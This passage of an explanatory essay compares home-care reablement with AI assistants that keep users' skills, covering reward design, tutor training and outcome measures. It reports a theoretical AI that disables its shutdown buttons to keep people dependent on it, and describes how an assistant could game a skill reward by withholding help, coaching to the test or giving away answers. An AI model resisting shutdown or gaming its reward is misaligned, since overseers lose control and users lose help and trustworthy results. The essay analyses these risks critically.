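| Assistant is gone | 0.71 bits | 1.83 bits |

If the assistant never breaks down, an empowerment reward gives it no reason to prefer doing-with help. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume that it might break down, so that it avoids making people depend on it. The middle row shows that this works in principle, though at a failure rate of one in ten the difference is only a tenth of a bit. Their long-term measure gives extra weight to times when people have little power, which would strengthen the effect. They also expect such an AI to teach people useful skills, but this is an intuition they haven't tested.

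In one simplified case in their mathematics, the AI can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently take away the power that people get from its help. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance that someone presses it, multiplied by the bits of power the AI's help provides, is less than about one. If its help provides ten bits, that chance must be less than about one in ten. Greater dependence therefore gives this AI more reason to prevent people from switching it off. The result applies to an idealised planner, not to any existing assistant, but it is a good reason not to make aided empowerment the whole reward.

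The measure also depends on whose empowerment the developer counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained simulated assistants to empower one user in small grid worlds that contained a second person. The assistant reduced the second person's influence over what happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions. An assistant might push a box out of its user's way and into the other person's.

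Other researchers use the same word in a sense that doesn't involve skill. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) judges whether a conversation disempowers someone partly by whether it distorts their beliefs or pushes them away from their own values. By that definition, a person can lose a skill and remain fully empowered. A company could therefore truthfully report that its assistant empowers people without checking what they can do on their own.

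### How an assistant could game an ability reward

An assistant could raise a reward for unaided performance without making anyone more able, most simply by withholding help. If only the later test counts, refusing to help today doesn't lower its reward. Including session results in the reward prevents such refusals only while the weight on skill is moderate. With *n* set to 50, a skill gap of 0.4 is worth 20 points, twice as much as ten perfect sessions. And if users who give up in frustration never take the test, they don't lower the average.

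Home care has a similar problem with discharge figures. In the New Zealand trial by King and colleagues, more people in the restorative group stopped needing home care, although the two groups later managed shopping and housework about equally well. There is no sign that the service withheld care to look good. But a funder that paid for each discharge would have counted them all as successes and given the service a reason to discharge more people.

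The reward would also rise if the assistant spent its effort on users who were going to improve anyway. It usually can't choose its users, but it could learn to offer practice mainly to keen beginners, and a developer could decide whose results to include. None of the trials described here documents a service picking easy clients on purpose, but groups can differ without anyone intending it. In the large Norwegian study, the reablement group was more motivated than the comparison group from the start. The reward should therefore compare each user with similar people who got different help.

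A subtler problem is that an assistant could coach the user for the test, which is possible even in the small model. If the bookkeeper has five doing-with sessions followed by five doing-for sessions, her skill ends at about 0.58. In the reverse order it ends at about 0.64, because the same amount of practice comes just before the test. An assistant that knew the test date could therefore raise her score by delaying practice until shortly beforehand.

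It could also teach her only the formulas on the test. Care has no exact parallel, but the gains in the GREAT trial were also limited to what people had practised. They still benefited because they had chosen the goals. It would be a problem if a developer chose the test and then treated the score as a measure of general ability.

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes training an AI tutor with a reward based on how well a simulated student solved a problem after discussing it with the tutor. The student could still see the conversation during the test, so the tutor could raise its reward by giving away the answer, and a second AI model had to check whether it had done so.

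*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) closed this loophole by testing the simulated student on a new problem with everything the tutor had said hidden. It also measured the student's ability before the conversation, so the tutor couldn't create an apparent gain by confusing the student first. Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either. A tutor trained on this reward without further rules gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations. With added rules against handing over solutions and making false statements, the figure was 31 per cent. The student's average gain was nearly identical with both tutors (0.23 and 0.25, where 1 means reaching a perfect score), so the reward for learning couldn't be used to tell them apart.

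Training also removed one of the most useful habits a tutor can have, which is asking students to work independently. The largest tutor never did this, because the test came after a single problem and the benefits of independent work appear over several. A developer who rewards unaided performance too soon may therefore end up with an assistant that never fades its help. The student was a language model with fixed abilities, which can't get bored or forget over time, so human students might respond differently to both tutors. The comparison of rewards also used only one training run for each version.

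### A limit or a setting instead of a weight

The reward in the small model is a weighted sum, with *n* as the weight on skill. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) also used a weighted sum in *Proximal State Nudging*, giving equal weight to learning and task results when they trained an assistant for a simulated spacecraft landing. A weighted sum is flexible and easy to optimise, but somebody has to choose the weight, and the right value of *n* depends on facts about the bookkeeper's life that the developer doesn't know. In the first version of the example, a weight of 1.4 favours doing-for help and a weight of 1.6 favours doing-with help, so a small error in *n* can reverse the decision.

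A weighted sum also lets one user's convenience offset another's loss of ability. If most users need formulas but don't want to write them, their slightly better sessions can outweigh a serious loss of skill among a few trainees.

The alternative is for the assistant to aim for the best session results while keeping the bookkeeper's unaided skill at or above a minimum she chooses. If she wanted to stay at 0.60, alternating between the two kinds of help would leave her at about 0.61 after ten sessions, with half the effort of practising every time. She would set no minimum for abilities she didn't care to keep. She is also much more likely to know that she wants to keep managing her own spreadsheets than that her future skill is worth 1.5 sessions.

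The tutoring experiment offers some support for limits. Earlier tutors needed a carefully tuned penalty for giving away answers. Macina and colleagues replaced it with their two yes-or-no rules, and the same settings worked for four sizes of model. But these rules limited what the tutor did, which another AI model could check by reading the conversation, whereas a limit on the user's skill requires testing the user. The tutor also did not always follow the rules, as the 31 per cent shows.

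Heitzig and Potham propose limiting an AI to requests that it doesn't expect to reduce people's long-term power. They warn that some such limits may be impossible to meet. The man with advancing dementia will become a less able cook whatever anyone does. A fixed limit would leave his helper with no permissible action, or would keep him practising for nothing. For him, the limit would have to be that his ability declines no faster than it would with good support.

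Anderson and colleagues prefer to let users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. Users can overrule the assistant or change its role at any time. In the small model, the concierge would have an *n* of zero, and the coach would have a limit on how far skill may fall. Anderson and colleagues argue that a menu isn't enough if the underlying model has learned mainly to please people, so the developer would have to train each role with its own reward. They also accept that the names and the default will steer people's choices. For example, "coach" may sound tiring to someone who would have welcomed the practice.

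The user's choice shouldn't always be final. The doctor who checks scans might choose the concierge, and her patients would bear the risk. Her hospital should set a minimum level of unaided skill, and she could choose how to stay above it.

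## Training care workers and AI assistants to help this way

Helpers may keep doing everything for people even when their organisation wants them to preserve people's abilities. Home care providers have tried to change this by training their staff, but the most thorough test of such training had disappointing results.

Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues (2021) randomly chose five of ten home care teams in the south of the Netherlands for Stay Active at Home, a programme that trained staff to encourage clients to do things themselves. They followed 313 staff and 264 clients for 12 months and reported in *Effectiveness Of A Staff Training Program To Stimulate Physical Activity In Homecare* that clients of the trained teams did no better than the others on time spent sitting, everyday activities, physical and psychological functioning, or falls.

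The training didn't clearly change the staff either. On average, trained staff were no more confident about encouraging clients than untrained staff. Those who followed the programme most closely were slightly more confident, but staff decided for themselves how closely to follow it. Spending on domestic help was 173 euros lower in the trained group, and no other cost differed.

Sitting time, the main outcome, was hard to change. In *Effects, costs and feasibility of the ‘Stay Active at Home’*, Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues (2018) planned to measure it by having clients wear a motion sensor on the wrist for a week. They note that older people typically spend 8 to 12 waking hours a day inactive. For the man with pneumonia, an extra half hour of dressing himself would be 5 per cent of a ten-hour total, and he does much of his dressing while sitting on the bed. But the training also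 had no detectable effect on the everyday activities it was meant to change, such as dressing.

### What the Dutch training involved

Rooijackers and colleagues studied how the programme went for the 154 staff who took part. It began with a two-hour meeting, followed over six months by one-hour team meetings on topics such as motivating clients, setting goals and talking to families. Nursing staff had five of these meetings, and domestic workers, who clean and do laundry, had three. There was a two-hour booster session at nine months. Going by the attendance figures, nursing staff received an average of about six hours of training. They had been working for 17 years on average, so they had many old habits to change.

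Slides took up much of those six hours. The trainers thought the meetings focused more on explaining skills than practising them, and that groups of about 14 made it easy for staff to avoid taking part. Staff particularly valued role-plays, but the ones with professional actors were in the booster session, which about a third of the remaining staff missed.

Some staff did describe changes. One district nurse used to write goals such as "showering" in the care plan. She learned to write instead that the client should try to wash his own upper body, so the next colleague would know to leave that to him. A domestic worker began arriving 10 to 15 minutes early to talk with new clients about what they could still do.

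These accounts come from people who had attended at least half the meetings, and one of the trainers interviewed them. Nobody watched them at work. The trial therefore can't show whether staff kept taking over, which would mean the programme needs better training, or whether they changed and their clients gained nothing, which would put the value of doing tasks with clients in doubt. Rooijackers and colleagues acknowledge that video or audio recordings would have given better information about what staff did.

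### Practice with feedback

Hanniffy and Kelly watched only three staff at work, all care assistants at a respite centre for people with dementia. They had worked there for about 14 years on average. All three had a care qualification and had attended the centre's own dementia course, so they didn't lack general training.

The researchers taught the care assistants to use least-to-most prompting when helping someone stand up, drink or brush their teeth, waiting three seconds before each increase in help. Each assistant got a spoken and written explanation, saw a demonstration, and practised in a role-play. A researcher then observed them with residents and corrected their mistakes after each observation.

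The assistants started the training at different times so that, if each improved only after starting, a general change at the centre would be an unlikely explanation. All three improved on all three tasks. Two weeks after each stage, they still handled 93 per cent of steps correctly on average. They also used the method for two tasks they hadn't trained on, helping someone eat a meal and put on a jumper.

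The very large effect sizes, from 3.3 to 12.9 standard deviations, compare each assistant with their own earlier scores, whereas the reablement trials measured differences between groups. An assistant could also score 100 per cent with a resident who did nothing, as long as the assistant gave the prompts in the right order. The assistants had volunteered and knew when someone was watching.

This experiment didn't measure residents' abilities, and the Dutch trial didn't measure what staff did. The older nursing home study by Baltes, Neumann and Zank comes closest to linking the two, since residents did more of their own self-care after staff learned to support it. Together these studies make observation with feedback look more promising than a course of meetings. It would also cost much more, because one observer can follow three people around a respite centre fairly easily, but observing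 154 people who work alone in clients' homes would take a team.

### What pulls helpers back to doing the task

Even a well-trained worker needs enough time in the visit to help clients do things themselves. Dutch nursing staff often made short visits at fixed times, and they told Rooijackers and colleagues that they took over tasks when the day was busy or a coworker was absent. If the man with pneumonia needs half an hour to dress and the next client needs her medicine at half past eight, the worker will probably do up his buttons for him.

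How an organisation is paid can add to this. The Dutch organisation received a fixed sum per client however much care it provided, and staff said this put them under less time pressure. An organisation paid by the hour loses income when a client needs fewer visits, and one paid by the task gains nothing by letting the task take longer. A fixed sum has the opposite risk, because the organisation keeps more money if it withdraws help early. Even with the fixed sum, the Dutch organisation's clients didn't benefit.

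Clients and families often want the worker to take over. Some clients felt too old or weak to do more themselves, or felt entitled to care, and some feared losing care if they managed too well. One woman was starting to do more for herself, but her son kept stopping her because the care worker would soon be there to do it. Staff found new clients easier to encourage because those clients had never known the old service. The trial enrolled existing clients, which may have made the staff's task harder.

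An AI assistant has no next client waiting, but its user is in a hurry and may expect an answer, much as the son expected a service. If a developer charges by use, it could earn more from a long conversation full of hints than from a finished formula, so it isn't obvious which kind of help this pricing favours.

Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets reward quick, pleasant exchanges and continued use, even when a person would do better with less. This account of the incentives is plausible, but they don't show that any company chose to have its assistant do tasks for users, instead of helping users do them, to earn more. They also mention that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, and that users complained again when a model seemed cold, so developers also face pressure from users in more than one direction.

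### What training on users' ratings would teach

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides evidence about what users reward. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

Their definition of disempowerment covers three kinds of harm: less accurate beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't really the user's own, and actions against the user's values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe. Telling a user that a government plot against them is real would count as severe distortion of reality. Writing every message a user sends to a partner, and saying when to send it, could count as distortion of action.

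One AI model filtered out conversations with almost no relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest. The stronger model's ratings fell within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time. That is good enough to find broad patterns, but many ratings could still be one level off on a scale with only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Out of a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

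To see how users rated such exchanges, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the transcript showed that someone had acted or judged against their own values, often because the person had expressed regret, but above average when it showed that someone had adopted a false belief.

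If a developer trained a reward model only on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it would learn that confirming a user's suspicions about her husband tends to earn approval, and training would push the assistant to confirm them more often. The assistant would learn to avoid a harm only if users noticed it before they rated the conversation, and users who come away believing something false have no reason to give a thumbs-down.

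Developers don't train only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common as the sample grew, but their frequency didn't change much. On these artificial prompts, the reward model didn't make the problem noticeably worse, but training with it wouldn't have removed it either.

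The thumbs ratings are also limited evidence, because only some users leave them, each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. The study's scale also puts help with technical tasks in the "none" category, so the bookkeeper could get every formula from the assistant without raising the count. The Turkish experiment is still better evidence that users overlook lost learning, because students with the plain chatbot learned less and didn't think they had.

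### Steering people towards what they can learn

If ratings don't register learning, a developer needs some other signal. Srivastava and colleagues built one into Proximal State Nudging (May 2026), a method for tasks in which a person and a computer share the controls. For each situation the person might get into, it estimates:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

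The program rescales this to lie between 0 and 1, looks a few moves ahead, and steers towards situations that offer a good mix of learnability and score. It also gives the user more control as learnability rises. If the computer normally supplies 80 per cent of the steering and learnability is 0.5, its share drops to 40 per cent.

The method is based on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. It uses the gap between the two scores as a proxy for this and doesn't model learning itself. The reasoning is that help makes little difference when a task is very easy or far too hard.

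That reasoning holds only if the help is weak, as a bookkeeping example with invented chances of success shows:

| Task | Alone | With a hint | With the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Totalling overdue invoices | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Building a cash-flow model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The gap is largest for the overdue invoices (0.35) when she gets hints, and those are probably the right thing for her to practise. If she gets full answers instead, the gap is largest for the cash-flow model (0.93), which she has almost no chance of building alone, and she would learn little from a finished spreadsheet. A developer who used this method with a capable assistant would therefore have to measure the gap with hints rather than full answers.

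Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on simulated learners landing a spacecraft. Learners who practised with it later landed better alone than those who had practised with other kinds of help or none. The researchers gave the computer only 10 per cent of the control because a larger share made the learners land worse alone and did not improve the assisted landings.

They then tested 60 people in a driving simulator, 30 on a race track and 30 on parallel parking. On the track, each person drove two laps alone, two practice laps, and two more alone. People who practised with nudging improved their lap times about five times as much as people who practised with ordinary shared steering. They also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. People who practised alone improved their lap times the most, but the nudged group gained more in smoothness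 and in how closely their driving resembled an expert's.

In the parking task, the nudged group improved more than both other groups, though the differences were clear mainly when the car started at an angle nobody had practised. From that angle, the nudged group's gain was more than seven times that of the shared-steering group. The shared-steering group was a weak comparison, because the computer supplied 80 per cent of the control and left the drivers little chance to learn. The study had ten people in each group and a session of about an hour, so it mainly shows that a learner can have some protection from crashes and still improve. The bookkeeper has less need of that protection, because a wrong formula does no damage when she tries it on a copy of her spreadsheet.

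### Tutors that practise on simulated students

Conversation has no steering wheel, so researchers who train AI tutors usually let them practise on another language model that plays the student. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* subtracted a penalty from the tutor's reward if AI judges found that it had given away the answer or otherwise taught badly. The researchers trained separate tutors with different penalties:

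| Penalty | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor told the student the answer. Raising the penalty didn't always help, since a tutor trained with a penalty of 0.75 gave away fewer solutions (10.6 per cent) than the one trained with 1.0. The student was solving the same problem with the conversation still in view, so the falling success rate doesn't show that stricter tutors taught less.

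Macina and colleagues, who hid the tutor's words and tested the student on a new problem, also examined how training changed their largest tutor's behaviour. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 per cent of its moves, and supplying answers fell from 15.5 to 2.2 per cent, as expected from their rules against giving away solutions. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9 to 21.8 per cent, although the tutor was not directly rewarded for them. The student could keep only its own words for the test, so it did better when the tutor got it to write out its reasoning. Encouragement did not help the student, which had no feelings, and the tutor continued to use little of it.

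This kind of training assumes that what helps the simulated student will also help a person. Macina and colleagues' student can't remember anything beyond the conversation, so "learning" means having useful notes in the conversation to work from. Even tutors that gave away the solution in 83 to 93 per cent of conversations produced almost half the gain of the best tutor, apparently because much of the student's benefit came from its own attempts.

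A more realistic simulated student might help. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) trained simulators on the records of 60 real learners of chess, English writing and mathematics. Each simulator learned first from many people's records and then from one person's. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 with instructions to imitate the player. This suggests that a model merely told to act confused may be a poor substitute for a real student when training a tutor.

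The simulators also moved to the correct answer after guidance 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues count this as a strength because a tutor can't learn from a student who ignores it. But the score measures whether the simulator reached the correct answer, not whether the real student did after the same advice, so a simulator that always followed guidance would score perfectly. The score also covers only the problem the tutor has just discussed, which makes it closer to a measure of aided performance than of lasting skill. Expert players preferred a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators to one trained with GPT-5.4, but their preference doesn't show that its pupils would play better a month later.

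*PEARL* (2026) instead specifies the simulated student's knowledge, habits of thought and ability to learn. Developers can then test a tutor on slow and quick learners, if they have described those learners correctly.

### Learning from records of real people

A developer can use records of what real people did instead of simulated students. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues first had 142 people make a series of decisions about suitable exercise for others. For each decision, a program randomly picked one of four kinds of support, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and advice only on request.

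From these records, the researchers estimated which support tended to lead to the best results for a given person and situation. They did this separately for accuracy on the decision itself and accuracy on later questions about the task, which gave them two rules for choosing support. Choosing support at random in the first stage avoids the confounding in ordinary chat logs, where people who get full answers are often in a hurry.

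In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the rule for accuracy worked consistently. The rule for learning produced significantly more learning than the accuracy rule only in the first experiment, and only among people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this was because learning gave a weak signal, showing up only in questions at the end, and because none of the four kinds of support reliably taught people much.

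Better training can't do much when no effective support is available. The method assumes that at least one available kind of help will teach the person something, and that the records include people like them. If no option on the list teaches the bookkeeper to write formulas, the program will only find the least bad one.

### Whether the training carries over

An assistant trained to tutor mathematics might go back to doing the work for a user who asks about a spreadsheet. Macina and colleagues found some carry-over within mathematics. Another AI model rated their smallest tutor's replies above human teachers' 78 per cent of the time on conversations the tutor hadn't been trained on. The figure was 56 per cent when the tutor was trained without the new-problem test. The researchers haven't shown that the training carries over to other subjects, or to users who never asked for a tutor.

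In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026) studied whether training carries over in a different kind of behaviour. They wanted older Claude models to stop misbehaving in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a different task. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

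By analogy, teaching an assistant why people's abilities matter, and when they don't, might work better than training it on thousands of tutoring sessions. An assistant that has learned only to withhold formulas could easily withhold a hotel address too. This is a guess, because the experiments were about misconduct, not how much help to give.

Care workers seem to be a counterexample. The Dutch staff heard many reasons for working this way and their clients didn't benefit, while Hanniffy and Kelly's care assistants practised three tasks and applied the method to two more. But the Dutch staff may have understood the reasons and had too little time to act on them in a twenty-minute visit. An AI assistant with the same understanding would not have that time limit, unless its reward penalised it for taking longer.

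### A default or a study mode

A developer also has to decide when the assistant should help this way. It could do so by default, or offer a study mode in which it gives hints and asks questions until the user turns the mode off.

Instructions alone can greatly improve a study mode. Macina and colleagues scored tutors from 0 to 1 on avoiding too much help. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 and their own largest tutor scored 0.76. When the prompt spelled out the judge's criteria, Claude's score rose to 0.97 and their tutor's only to 0.86. This suggests that a developer may not need special training for a mode the user has chosen, though having the criteria in the prompt naturally helps the score. Training seems more useful for the default, when nobody has told the assistant to teach.

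Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that serves people's long-term well-being. Making the mode opt-in avoids paternalism, but it then helps only the people who turn it on, and Anderson and colleagues give no figures on who would.

The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. When they offered an AI's advice on request, people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking, rarely asked for it. If such people generally ignore optional features, a study mode will mostly attract those who already enjoy effort and might have practised anyway. But the people in the experiment were declining advice rather than a lesson, so they may have preferred to decide for themselves.

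The default probably matters more than whether a setting exists. In the British fractions experiment, where the assistant gave guidance by default, people seldom asked for the full answer. But they had signed up to practise. A bookkeeper with invoices to send would ask every time, and the extra step would only annoy her.

A school or employer could turn study mode on for trainees, much as the Turkish students got the hint-giving chatbot without choosing it. A well-timed offer to teach would reach other users who would never have looked for the mode in the settings.

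## Measuring whether users keep their abilities

A developer who adds a study mode or changes the default still has to find out whether users end up more able. Reablement services face the same problem. They test what people do, ask people to rate themselves, and check what care people use afterwards, but each measure can mislead.

### What tests, ratings and records miss

The Barthel Index is a checklist of ten basic activities, including eating, dressing and climbing stairs. An assessor scores how much help the person needs with each one, by watching or by asking someone who knows. In a common version, the total runs from 0 to 20. The man with pneumonia would score 0 out of 2 for dressing on a morning when a worker dresses him, and 1 when he does everything except the buttons.

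The assessor is supposed to score what people actually do, so Emily, whom staff spoon-fed, would have scored 0 for eating even though she could feed herself. Someone can also score the full 20 and still be unable to shop or cook, because the index covers only basic activities.

The Short Physical Performance Battery, which the large Norwegian study used, is closer to a test of capacity. The person stands with their feet in increasingly difficult positions, walks a short distance, and gets up from a chair five times, earning up to four points for each part. But the test doesn't involve the hands or measure how well someone dresses, so a person could learn to dress themselves and still get the same score.

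Self-ratings such as the COPM can cover anything the person cares about, including problems that nobody would notice in a chair test, though people's standards shift and they usually know what help they had. *Measures from ASCOF, England* (2025) includes a survey of people who receive long-term care. ASCOF is the adult social care outcomes framework, the government's set of measures for council services. In the survey, 6.8 per cent said their need to keep clean and presentable was partly met or unmet, compared with 23.0 per cent for social contact and 31.2 per cent for how they spend their time. The survey leaves out people who stopped needing care after reablement, so it can't show whether those people are lonelier without the visits.

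Records of later care are the cheapest measure because councils already keep them. The records also include people who would never return a questionnaire. But they show what care people received, which can be very different from what they can do.

### England's two figures

In the year to March 2025, 77.1 per cent of people new to council care needed no ongoing support straight after reablement. The figure ranged from 68.5 per cent in the West Midlands to 86.0 per cent in the South West.

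"Straight after" means within seven days. A woman who manages for ten days and then asks for a daily visit counts as a success. So does a man whose daughter now dresses him, or one who pays an agency himself without involving the council.

The other figure covers people aged 65 and over who leave hospital and get reablement. It used to be the share who were at home on the 91st day, which was 83.8 per cent in 2023–24. For 2024–25, the government replaced it with the share who stayed in the community throughout the first 12 weeks, which was 60.7 per cent.

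This doesn't mean that services got much worse, because the measure changed. According to the data quality statement for *Measures from ASCOF, England*, the old measure recorded only where people were on one day, while the new one also counts emergency readmissions and deaths at any point in the 12 weeks. If the man with pneumonia went back into hospital for four days in the third week and then came home, the old measure would have counted him as a success, but the new one would count him as a failure, even though he might dress himself equally well in either case. The new measure also covers the whole year instead of three months, and includes only reablement at home.

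Of the 47,210 people who didn't stay in the community, 89 per cent were readmitted to hospital in an emergency, and under 5 per cent moved into long-term council-arranged residential or nursing care. Many of those readmissions may have had little to do with everyday abilities. A person can also stay at home for all 12 weeks while somebody else does everything for them.

Councils still use such figures as evidence of independence. Under the heading "Helping people stay independent after hospital", Gloucestershire County Council's *How we're performing* reports that 76.5 per cent of older people were still living at home 12 weeks later. Kent County Council's *Adult Social Care and Health Key Performance Indicators and Activity Performance 2025/2026* still tracks the older 91-day figure. National figures for 2025–26 are due in December 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's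 announcement of *Measures from the adult social care outcomes framework, England* (2026).

### Better figures without better abilities

A council can improve its reablement figures by choosing who gets reablement or by giving less care afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and that after reablement 90 per cent of the 700 fitter applicants and 50 per cent of the 300 frailer ones would need no further support. These numbers are invented, and people's abilities are the same in every row of the table.

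| What the council does | People counted | Counted as successes | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone reablement | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| Gives it only to the fitter people | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| Gives it to everyone, then refuses care to 60 who need it and records no further need | 1,000 | 840 | 84% |
| Does the same, but records that the 60 may need support | 940 | 780 | 83% |

The last row follows a real rule, under which the statisticians leave out anyone whose record suggests they may need further support but shows no such support soon afterwards. The council therefore can't count the 60 as successes, but its figure still rises by five points.

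Some selection is unavoidable. Only 5.7 per cent of people aged 65 and over who left hospital in 2024–25 got council reablement, although this excludes similar NHS-funded services. Places are also hard to get. The Care Quality Commission's *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25* linked 26 per cent of delayed discharges among people who had spent at least two weeks in an acute hospital to problems accessing rehabilitation, reablement and recovery services.

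"No further action" is also a common result for people who never had reablement. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Adult social care activity report 2024 to 2025* (2025) gives it as the outcome of 71 per cent of new clients' requests for support. Many of those people got advice or a referral elsewhere, so the figure isn't a count of refusals. But it shows that "no further action" describes what the council did, whether or not the person is managing.

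None of these figures shows that a council turned frail people away to improve its results. The government's commentary says regional differences may partly reflect access to reablement and the health of those offered it. Record-keeping can also affect the figures. Rutland's software labelled people "unknown" if they had no later service, so the official method would have discarded many of its successes. The department used an earlier set of Rutland's records instead.

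### An agreed list of outcomes

English councils measure reablement in different ways, which makes their services hard to compare. Agencies that work for several councils have to report different results to each.

*Agreeing priority outcomes for reablement* is a Delphi study by Jo Crichton and Geraldine Macdonald that began in May 2025. It is meant to produce a core outcome set, a standard list of outcomes for every service to measure. A search of a database of core outcome set projects, last updated in April 2026, found 31 related to rehabilitation and no others for reablement.

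The researchers planned to ask up to 250 people in and around Bristol, including service users, relatives and staff, to rate possible outcomes from 1 to 9. An outcome gets onto the list if at least 70 per cent rate it 7 or higher and no more than 15 per cent rate it 3 or lower. Practitioners can't outvote service users and carers, because both groups have to agree. People can suggest other outcomes, but only changes a person may experience because of reablement, which seems to exclude savings for the council.

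The study was due to finish in August 2026, but its register entry still lists it as ongoing and gives no results. Even with an agreed list, someone would have to decide how to measure each item. If people agreed that getting out of the house matters, for example, it could be measured by counting trips, asking whether the person is satisfied, or testing whether they can manage the front steps.

A developer could likewise let users vote on which abilities to measure, because engineers can easily choose abilities that are convenient to test but that few users care about.

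### When people would have changed anyway

The cheapest way to test an assistant would be to measure users' abilities before and after six months of using it. This doesn't work well in care, because people's abilities change whether or not they get reablement. Here are two invented examples, using the 20-point Barthel Index:

| | Start | Three months later, with reablement | Three months later, without it | Change from start | Effect of reablement |
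|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man recovering from pneumonia | 12 | 18 | 17 | +6 | +1 |
| Woman with dementia | 14 | 12 | 10 | −2 | +2 |

Reablement helped the woman more than the man, although a before-and-after comparison shows him improving and her declining. His pneumonia was clearing up, so most of his gain would have come anyway. She lost two points but would have lost four without reablement.

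For people who get reablement, nobody can observe the outcomes in the "without it" column. Researchers call these outcomes the counterfactual, and the best way to estimate them is with a randomly assigned control group. In the Swedish trial, both groups improved, so a study of the reablement group alone would have reported a success.

The same error can make an AI assistant look better or worse than it is. A trainee bookkeeper will probably be better at formulas in six months whichever assistant she uses, because she is doing the job every day. An experienced bookkeeper who has just become a manager may get worse at them however good her assistant is. Comparing each of them with her own earlier score would credit the assistant for the trainee's progress and blame it for the manager's decline.

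### A six-month study of an assistant

Most existing experiments that take the assistant away do so within an hour, so they can't show how months of use affect users' abilities. A longer study could compare two versions of a company's assistant. Version A gives a bookkeeper the formula she asks for. Version B also gives her the formula, and offers hints and practice when she shows signs of wanting to learn.

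The company recruits bookkeepers and asks each one which abilities she wants to keep. It has to ask at the start, because if it waited for the results, it could count only the people who benefited as the ones who cared, which would make almost any product look good. Everyone then takes a supervised test without AI. A computer randomly assigns each person to version A or B only after the test.

For the next six months, participants do their normal work. Nobody reminds them to practise, since real users wouldn't get reminders either. The main comparison counts everyone in their assigned group, even those who ignored every hint, because an assistant whose hints people ignore doesn't help them much.

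Each person takes the next unaided test a few days after last using the assistant, so that the short-lived effect of having just used AI isn't mistaken for a loss of skill. The tasks should be new. If people spent six months on overdue invoices, the test could have them work out sales by region from a spreadsheet they have never seen. It should also include a formula with a hidden mistake, since noticing mistakes may be the part of the skill they need most. The people marking the test shouldn't know which version of the assistant each person had.

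After the test, everyone goes back to the version they were using before. A second test three months later shows whether any gap is growing or closing. The company could also add a short refresher and test people again right after it. If a bookkeeper recovers her old skill in twenty minutes, she has lost much less than her first score suggests.

The study also needs to record the drawbacks of version B. If it adds two minutes to each formula and a bookkeeper asks for 20 formulas a week, she spends more than 17 extra hours on them over six months. She may think a slightly better test score isn't worth the extra time. The company should therefore measure how long her work takes, how good the work is with the assistant, how stressed she is, and whether she feels in control of her job.

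This design compares two assistants, so it can't show whether either is better than no assistant. Testing that would require a third group to work without AI for six months, and few employers would agree to that. A developer who only has to choose between versions doesn't need the third group.

### How many people it needs

The number of people depends on how small an effect the company wants to detect. With two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

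*n* per group = 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive if the versions are the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size *d*.

For an effect of 0.3, the study needs 15.7 / 0.09, or 175 people per group. If 20 per cent drop out, it has to start with 175 / 0.8, or 219 per group. For an effect of 0.1, it needs 1,570 per group even if nobody drops out.

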